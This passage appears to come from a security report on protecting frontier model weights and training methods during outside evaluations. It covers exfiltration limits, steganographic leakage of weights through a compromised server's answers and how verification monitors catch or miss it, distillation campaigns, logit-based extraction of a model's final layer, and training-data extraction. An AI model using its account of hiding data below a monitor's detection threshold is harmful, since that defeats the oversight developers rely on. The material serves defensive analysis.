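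When the weights stay on the developer's servers, their size helps protect them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A developer that limits how fast data can leave the server therefore has more time to notice a theft.

Text needs very little of this capacity. Suppose an evaluator sends 1.7 million requests over four months and each answer is 500 tokens long. At four bytes per token, the answers total about 3.4 gigabytes, a third of one percent of the model's size. If the evaluation has its own server, the developer could cap total outgoing data at 10 gigabytes, which is enough for the answers but far too little for the weights.

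Deeper access makes such a limit harder to set. If the model produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and each takes two bytes, reading a single layer yields about 8 kilobytes per token, about 2,000 times as much data as the text. Over the same four months, that would be about 7 terabytes, several times the size of the model. To keep a tight limit, the developer has to have the evaluator analyze activations on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

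Images, sound and video also need more bandwidth. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a typical user receives about 240,000 bits of text a day, but about 12 million bits if the service also sends one image. They suggest separating the server that holds the language model from the machines that produce other media, so that the language model's server can keep a bandwidth limit suited to text.

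A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their versions have to run quickly and be usable immediately. A thief can accept more damage to the model and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original.

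If the same compression worked on a trillion-weight model, transferring it at 1 megabit a second would take about 13 days instead of 93. There is little evidence that it would work. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they gave it much less repair training. At about 3 bits per weight, it scored 65.5%. They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test the compressed model's performance.

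A developer should account for compression when setting its limit. The 10-gigabyte total is still far below the size of a trillion weights compressed to 1.15 bits each, which take up about 144 gigabytes. If the 160-fold compression held for a model that large, the weights would take up only 12.5 gigabytes, and the limit would leave little margin.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A limit on outgoing data can't block all of it, because the model's answers have to get out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in its answers. At many points in a text, several next words would be plausible, so the attacker can hide a message in the choice between them, a technique called steganography.

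Their defense relies on the server's choices not being truly random, since the server makes them using a number called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second, trusted server can process the same conversation and check whether each token is the one the seed should produce.

The check is imperfect because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs. To avoid detection, an attacker has to make changes that look like these small rounding differences.

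Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion weights, the attacker could send less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server would allow. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one. The trusted server needs to check only a random sample of answers, and checking a finished answer takes less computing time than writing it.

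The result assumes that the logs and the trusted server are secure, that the attacker doesn't know which answers will be checked, and that the weights can leave only through the answers. Compressing the weights would also reduce the gain. If the attacker needed only 1.15 bits per weight instead of 8, the 200 days would fall to about 29.

Slowing the connection helps only if the developer is likely to notice the theft in the extra time. If the chance of discovery is p on each day, the theft goes unnoticed for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of 0.1%, which would give a 200-day theft an 82% chance of success. At a daily chance of 2%, a 200-day theft would succeed less than 2% of the time, but a 29-day theft would still succeed more than half the time. Better detection may therefore help more than a slower connection.

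Detection is difficult because a busy server produces so many tokens. A check that wrongly flagged only one token in 10,000 would still raise seven or eight false alarms in 250 answers of 300 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classified as dangerous. This method raised alarms on nearly all harmless traffic and missed the simpler of two attacks entirely.

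Their own method accumulates evidence across whole answers. It first measures how often normal answers contain a mismatch too large to be a near-tie. Suppose this happens in at most 5% of them. The monitor starts with a score of 1. At its most sensitive setting, each answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5, and each answer without one halves it. On normal traffic the average multiplier is at most 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Three suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to about 1,158.

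The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as future traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four public models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. It detected the simpler attack every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. In the harder attack, the attacker knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties. The monitor detected this attack on two of the models when the attacker sent data fast enough. On the other two, it detected almost nothing within 250 answers because their normal traffic contained more large mismatches.

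One of the attacks it missed sent about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, or nearly three years on a service that sends a terabyte of text a day. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits each would cut this to about five months. But sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers, and the key could give an attacker another way to get the weights.

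Evaluations also fit poorly with the monitor's main assumption, that new traffic will resemble past traffic, because evaluators send unusual prompts and change them in response to what they find. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that such changes may require setting up the monitor again. A developer could do this with its own trusted runs of the evaluator's tests.

### Enclaves, no-export environments and on-site work

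To protect against theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments), confidential inference systems (which protect data while the model runs), and no-export environments. All three are meant to let an evaluator use the weights without being able to take them away.

An enclave is most useful if the model has to run on somebody else's hardware, because it could let an evaluator host the model without being able to read the weights. It protects the weights file but doesn't make the outputs safe. If the program inside can return enough activations, the evaluator can still reconstruct a layer from them.

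It is unclear whether enclaves can now handle a frontier-size model. Tlaie and Farrell left the question open in March 2025, and the RUSI recommendations of May 2026 don't specify what size of model the technology can support. A model spread over a dozen or more processors also needs protection for the data passing between them. A developer should test an enclave with the actual model before relying on it, and check that the evaluator's work still runs at a usable speed.

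A no-export environment needs less special hardware. The evaluator works on the developer's machines through a remote screen, and the developer checks any file before it leaves. This protects weights well because they are so large. If one photograph of the screen captured 5,000 bytes, an evaluator would need 200 million photographs to copy a terabyte. The same camera could capture a document about training methods in a few minutes, so the arrangement does much less to prevent capability reconstruction.

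On-site work avoids sending weights over an outside network, but it can bring an evaluator close to the hardware. Brown and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis by assuming that the attacker can't plug in a storage device. Someone who could connect a drive that writes a gigabyte per second would copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, and a limit on outgoing network traffic wouldn't stop them. Visitors should therefore work well away from the servers, at terminals that can't read the weight files or accept outside storage.

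Developers that send weights to an evaluator have to rely more on rules. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff, logging and reviewing sessions, and requiring the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. The developer can ask for proof that the evaluator deleted its copy, but cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

### Signs of a theft under way

Inference servers do one narrow job, so a theft may stand out more than it would on an office network. But Brown and colleagues warn that demand for computing power varies so much that an attacker's activity could be lost in it. Most signs also have innocent explanations:

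| Sign | Possible theft | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More data leaves than the answers account for | Someone is copying the weights over the network | An evaluator is downloading permitted results |
| A program reads all the weight files when no server is starting up | Someone is preparing a copy | A routine backup |
| An inference server does unexplained computing or stores large new files | Someone is compressing the weights | Maintenance or a surge in demand |
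| Answers differ from the trusted server's too often | The server is hiding data in its text | A software bug or changed settings |
| The server sends output that matches no request | Someone is using the server to send data out | A logging fault |
| Many accounts send similar requests | They are collecting hidden data, or distilling the model | Automated tests |

The developer needs to know what normal evaluation traffic looks like before it can interpret these signs. It can ask the evaluator for a schedule of large tests and downloads, then investigate anything outside it. Someone must also have the authority to disconnect the server immediately. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if 10,000 compromised servers each leaked a small part of the weights, the theft could be over before anyone could respond.

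None of these signs would appear on the developer's systems if an evaluator copied weights it already held. The developer might learn of the theft only when the model turned up online, as LLaMA did. Brown and colleagues suggest a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where a copy came from. In their test on one layer of a small model, the pattern survived further training, but they didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose. If each evaluator's copy carried a different mark, the developer could at least tell which copy had leaked.

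## Model theft through the model's answers

An attacker can steal from a model in two ways using only queries. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers and can gain much of the original's value. In parameter extraction, an attacker calculates some of the model's weights from the numbers the interface returns. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused rivals of distillation on a huge scale. Researchers have extracted parameters from commercial models, but only from a single layer.

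### Training on another model's answers

Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model.

The simplest method needs only text. The rival sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. The loss function is

L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

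where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. Training raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote.

If the interface also returns the teacher's probability p for every token in the vocabulary, the rival can use a loss that compares the two models' full distributions:

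L(full) = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here v runs through the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher gives "quickly" a probability of 60%, "slowly" 30% and "badly" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. If the teacher writes "quickly", the text loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Training on that loss raises the probability of "quickly" and lowers the other two, even though the student's probability for "slowly" is already too low. The full loss is about 0.97, and its minimum, reached when the student matches the teacher, is about 0.90. Training on the full loss moves all three probabilities toward the teacher's by raising "quickly" and "slowly" and lowering "badly".

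A student trained on text alone would eventually learn the same probabilities, because the errors average out over many samples. But estimating that 60% to within about one percentage point takes around 2,400 samples of the same word in the same context, while one set of log-probabilities gives it at once. In practice, the advantage of log-probabilities is smaller, because the student also learns from similar contexts. To use them, the rival also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, or has to convert between the two sets of tokens.

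Customers rarely get a model's full probability distribution over next tokens. In early 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they knew of no commercial interface that returned it, though some gave log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. An evaluator with deeper access may therefore get better data for training a copy of the model than any customer could.

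A raw chain of thought also gives the student model more to learn from. If a model solves a math problem and returns only "17", the student has a token or two to train on, and they don't show the method. If the model also returns 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the student can train on 2,000 more token predictions. It can also reuse many of the reasoning steps on other problems.

Distillers seem willing to put effort into obtaining a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still train on it. An evaluator whose login shows the raw chain of thought gets the original reasoning directly.

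The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores each against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. A score may be a single token, so capping the length of the teacher's answers would do little to prevent this.

### How close the copy gets

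Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing: accuracy, which means matching the target's performance in some area, and fidelity, which means matching its behavior on every input. Distillation is mostly used for accuracy, since a company that wants a good coding model doesn't need one that makes the same mistakes as Claude.

The copy is likely to be weakest in areas where the rival asked few questions and on long tasks. Its training transcripts show how the original model continues from the original's own steps, but in use the copy has to continue from its own mistakes. If it goes wrong at 1% of steps and never recovers, it will finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. A test of single answers could miss this weakness.

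Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because the distilled model is trained on refusals only if the rival's prompts trigger them and the rival leaves them in the training data. A rival could still add its own safeguards.

How much ability the accused companies gained is much less clear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. Measuring them properly would require training the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and comparing the results. Anthropic can't do this for a rival's model because it has neither the rival's training data nor the model as it stood before the distillation.

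### The accusations from January 2025 to September 2026

The public dispute began in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app on the iPhone. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies under investigation.

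OpenAI repeated the charge on February 12, 2026, in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes its complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had moved on from collecting chains of thought to longer processes that combined synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement-style training.

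Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time it published.

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in a memo that coordinated campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also said that the resulting models only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost. The State Department sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied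 the accusations and, according to TechRadar, said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting responses from Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes Anthropic's letter to two US senators about more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) names the three companies that Anthropic had accused in February and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The US agencies believe that the six extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

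Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) two days after the advisory. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It names at least seven Chinese laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). China responded to the American campaign by threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

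The table gives Anthropic's figures for exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Date of claim | Exchanges | Period of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Weeks to months |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Weeks to months |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Weeks to months |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 |
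| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | September 2026 | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. In February, Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch in such a coordinated way.

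In the larger Alibaba operation, more than 3,500 accounts all used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The shared prompt suggests a single organizer, but these are Anthropic's own findings, and outsiders can't check the account records.

The number of exchanges with a model doesn't show how many of its answers ended up in a training set. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. Both companies could have saved the replies for training, but they could also have used some of them only to serve customers.

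NSA, CISA and FBI make the broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not quantify how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

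The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek can't have trained the original R1 on GPT-5's answers.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the evidence, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation explains some of the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress and so strengthens the case for these restrictions. Computer Weekly notes that American developers have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

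Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that the American company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to an OpenAI announcement cited by Engadget. So distillation from a competitor's closed model does happen, but none of these cases involves an evaluator.

### Calculating real weights from log-probabilities

Distillation copies a model's behavior without revealing its weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered some of a model's weights using only the kind of access paying customers had.

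In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h hidden numbers, g, by a weight matrix, W, to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The logits are therefore z = Wg. The number h, called the model's width or hidden dimension, is much smaller than l. For example, one version of LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Suppose a tiny model has two hidden numbers, a and b, and four tokens whose logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. The attacker sees only the values of the logits and doesn't know how the model computes them.

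| Prompt | Hidden numbers (not visible) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The logits for prompt C equal twice those for B minus those for A. The logits for any other prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The rank of the table, meaning the most rows one can pick without any being a combination of the others, therefore stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker adds, which reveals the model's width.

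On a real model, the attacker does the same with thousands of prompts. Because of rounding, no row is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker calculates singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. The values drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia 1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For five of six public models, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

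The calculation also yields the last layer, W, but multiplied by an unknown square table, G. Nobody can recover W from the logits alone, because a model with WG as its last layer and suitably adjusted hidden numbers would produce the same logits.

OpenAI's interface did not return complete logits, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users make chosen tokens more likely by adding a bias to their logits. A log-probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For example, if the top token has a logit of 8 and a rare token has a logit of 3, a bias of 6 raises the rare token to 9. The attacker sees that the rare token is now 1 above the top token, subtracts the bias of 6,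 and learns that its original logit was 5 below the top token's.

Each query can boost four tokens and keep the top one for comparison. Finding a width of 2,048 requires measuring slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about 1.1 million queries at four tokens per query. Extracting the whole layer takes more queries because the attacker must measure every token in the vocabulary.

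Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to try this on five models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

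OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers deleted the data from the attack.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defenses, Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding queries that use both log-probabilities and a bias, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. Hiding log-probabilities altogether isn't enough if users can still set a bias, because an attacker can raise a token's bias little by little until the model outputs that token, then use the bias to work out the logit.

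A developer could accidentally make this attack possible again by giving an evaluator an interface that returns complete logits. Each token of output would then supply a full row of the table, and one text of about 4,100 tokens would reveal a width of 4,096 along with the scrambled layer. But an evaluator measuring the probability of a particular dangerous answer needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens in that answer. If the interface returned nothing else, finding the same width in this way would take about 17 million queries, or more than three years at ten queries a minute.

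Stealing one layer probably does little damage. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. A developer deciding whether to give an evaluator log-probabilities should worry more about how much they would help someone distill the model.

### An evaluation beside a distillation campaign

A large evaluation can generate as much traffic as a small distillation campaign. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks, such as fixing a software bug or breaking into a test network. If the model tries each task ten times and each attempt takes 100 exchanges, the evaluation produces 200,000 exchanges. At 500 tokens per answer, the evaluator collects 100 million tokens, and perhaps several times more if it also records the model's raw chain of thought.

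The table applies the same 500 tokens to Anthropic's figures. The real answers may have been much longer or shorter.

| | Exchanges | Tokens written, at 500 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical evaluation | 200,000 | 100 million |
| DeepSeek, February claim | 150,000 | 75 million |
| MiniMax, February claim | 13 million | 6.5 billion |
| Alibaba, September claim | 151 million | 75.5 billion |

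Comparisons like this should count only the text the model produces. An agent usually resends the whole record of its work at every step. If that record averages 20,000 tokens, the evaluation takes in 4 billion tokens while producing 100 million, and counting the input could make it look like one of the agencies' "billions of tokens" campaigns.

The evaluation stands out even more if the developer counts requests per account. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account, less than one a minute. An evaluator sending ten requests a minute from a single account sends 14,400 a day. A per-account limit would therefore restrict the evaluator long before the distiller.

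Many of the other warning signs can also fit an evaluation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. An automated evaluation run from a new login may well do both. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of requests in a few areas, repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training. Coding evaluations fit this description too.

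The variety of tasks is more useful for detecting distillation. An evaluator repeats the same 200 tasks to find out how often the model succeeds, while a distiller training by reinforcement learning wants tens of thousands of different ones. The developer can ask beforehand how many tasks the evaluator plans to run and of what type, then look into anything outside the plan. This would expose the dishonest chemist from the earlier example, since her laboratory has no reason to send several hundred thousand questions about programming and law. An insider at a company that tests coding could hide much more easily by adding a few thousand extra coding tasks.

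Monitoring also fails if the insider copies the evaluation's own transcripts instead of sending extra queries. At four bytes per token, 100 million tokens take up 400 megabytes, which fits on a phone. Martindale describes a similar difficulty in the wider market, where companies can buy other people's conversations with a model and the developer never sees a suspicious request. Controlling where the transcripts are stored and who can download them may matter more than monitoring queries.

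### What the defenses cost an evaluator

At ten requests a minute, the 200,000 exchanges would take about 14 days. That fits within the 20 business days the EU Code treats as appropriate, but not within the one week some evaluators have had. A developer could instead allow fast requests up to a fixed total, say 250,000, and let the evaluator ask for more if a test fails. This would limit how much a thief could collect and hardly slow honest work.

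Reviewing queries takes staff time. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each exchange, reading 1% of the evaluation takes about 67 hours. Reviewing also shows the developer the evaluator's private tests, which the developer could then use in training so that its next model scores well on them. Having a security team review the logs without sharing them with the people who train the models would reduce this risk, but the evaluator would have to trust the team not to share them.

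Secretly changing the answers would be worse for an evaluation. The US agencies recommend subtle alterations for suspected distillers, and Help Net Security lists shallower reasoning and a silent switch to a weaker model among the options. If the developer's software mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would unknowingly report on the wrong model. Suppose a model completes a 100-step task 60% of the time, and the change adds a 1% chance of fatal error at each step. Its success rate would fall to about 22%, and a dangerous ability could look much less serious than it is. The developer should exempt the evaluator's accounts and confirm this in writing, though the exemption makes a stolen login more useful to an attacker.

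Adding noise to log-probabilities also makes an evaluator's measurements less accurate. If the typical error is 0.1 per token and the errors are independent, the total log-probability of a 100-token answer will typically be off by about 1, so the estimated probability of that answer will be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

Stricter identity checks are little burden for an established evaluator, but small research groups may find them harder to pass. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because distillers most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks may not keep distillers out for long. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren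 (2026) doubts that the American government's plan to fight distillation will frighten China's AI laboratories.

An output watermark would help after a theft by showing where a rival's training data came from. At each step, the server uses a secret key to mark about half the vocabulary as favored and makes those tokens slightly more likely. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are favored. If the watermark raises this to 60%, a sample of 1,000 tokens will contain about 600 favored tokens instead of 500, which is more than six standard deviations above chance.

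A student trained on watermarked text might pick up a weaker bias toward the favored tokens. If those tokens made up 51% of its output, the developer would need about 100,000 tokens from the student for an equally clear result, and could afford to buy them if the rival sells access to the student. If the developer used a different watermark key for each evaluator, it could also tell whose transcripts had leaked.

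It is doubtful that the pattern would survive a real campaign. The data cleaning that OpenAI describes could remove it, especially if the rival rewrites the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for defensive changes. Code and mathematics also leave less room for the pattern because they allow less choice between words. The watermark slightly changes the model's behavior, so an evaluator should know whether it is on.

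## Capability reconstruction from knowledge of how a model was made

Capability reconstruction depends on knowledge of how the developer made a model, which Hurel and colleagues call "process knowledge". Someone with this knowledge can build a similar model and then use the same methods to build its successor. A stolen copy, by contrast, loses value as newer models overtake it.

### What counts as process knowledge

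Process knowledge is information that a developer learned while making a model and that a user of the finished model can't readily see. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What it saves a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Code makes up 30% of the training text | Training many small models to find a good proportion |
| Filtering | The score below which the developer discards a web page | Building and tuning a filter |
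| Training environments | Programming tasks with automatic tests, for reinforcement learning | Writing thousands of tasks and repairing those a model can cheat on |
| Alignment methods | The rules a grader uses to reward or penalize refusals | Finding out by trial how to avoid refusing too much or too little |
| Hardware layout | How thousands of chips divide up one training run | Idle chips and crashed runs |
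| Failed experiments | A change that helped small models and harmed large ones | Repeating the mistake |

Failed experiments are easy to overlook because running the model doesn't require them. Suppose a developer tried 20 training methods at $2 million each and only one worked. A rival testing them in random order would need 10.5 attempts on average to find it, costing $21 million. A single sentence naming the right method would save the rival $19 million. Even learning that one method fails would reduce the average by half an attempt, saving $1 million.

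A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model the same day but can't read from the file how it was made. A rival with the training recipe still has to train its own model. That model may contain nothing taken from the original, so a watermark in the original's weights can't show where the rival got its methods.

Some attacks fit both model theft and capability reconstruction. For example, an attacker with an ordinary login might get a model to recite the examples used to train it to refuse dangerous requests. Studying them to learn how the developer writes such examples is capability reconstruction. Training another model directly on them is closer to distillation, which RUSI counts as theft. In either case, the developer has to stop the model from reciting the examples.

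### What Linwei Ding took from Google

RUSI's example of capability reconstruction is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He was an employee, not an outside evaluator, and the secrets he took concerned the infrastructure for training models.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors said he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and then uploaded them as PDFs (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). A security system that monitors only downloads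 of the original files could miss such copying.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his ID card to make it look as though he was at the office.

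At the trial, prosecutors argued that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build. His lawyers replied that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. They also denied that the documents were trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had already published some of the information in patents.

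In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling.

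On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, Mint reports. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

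No public evidence shows that anyone rebuilt a Google model or supercomputer from the documents, and Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct. The case is good evidence that one employee can take a large amount of process knowledge over many months, but not that a rival can turn it into a working system.

The real-world case also fits poorly with RUSI's own ratings, because it concerns computing infrastructure. Hurel and colleagues rate information about infrastructure as a low risk for capability reconstruction and information about training data as a high one. The ratings may still suit evaluators, who seldom need chip designs but often ask what data a model was trained on.

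### Recovering training data from a finished model

An attacker who can't see a developer's training data may be able to get some of it from the model. Language models memorize parts of their training text, especially passages that appear many times, and sometimes repeat them word for word.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), using OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 600,000 samples of text and looked for ones the model found suspiciously easy to predict. Their main measure was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

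perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If the average log-probability is −3, the perplexity is about 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. At −0.1 it is about 1.1, so the model is nearly certain of every token.

Low perplexity alone is a weak sign of memorization, because any model can predict a phrase repeated fifty times. One of their checks therefore compared the model's score with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the text. If a string compresses badly but the model predicts it confidently, the model has probably memorized it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help, and confirmed that 604 were memorized, including some people's names and contact details. The method needs the model's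 log-probabilities as well as its text output.

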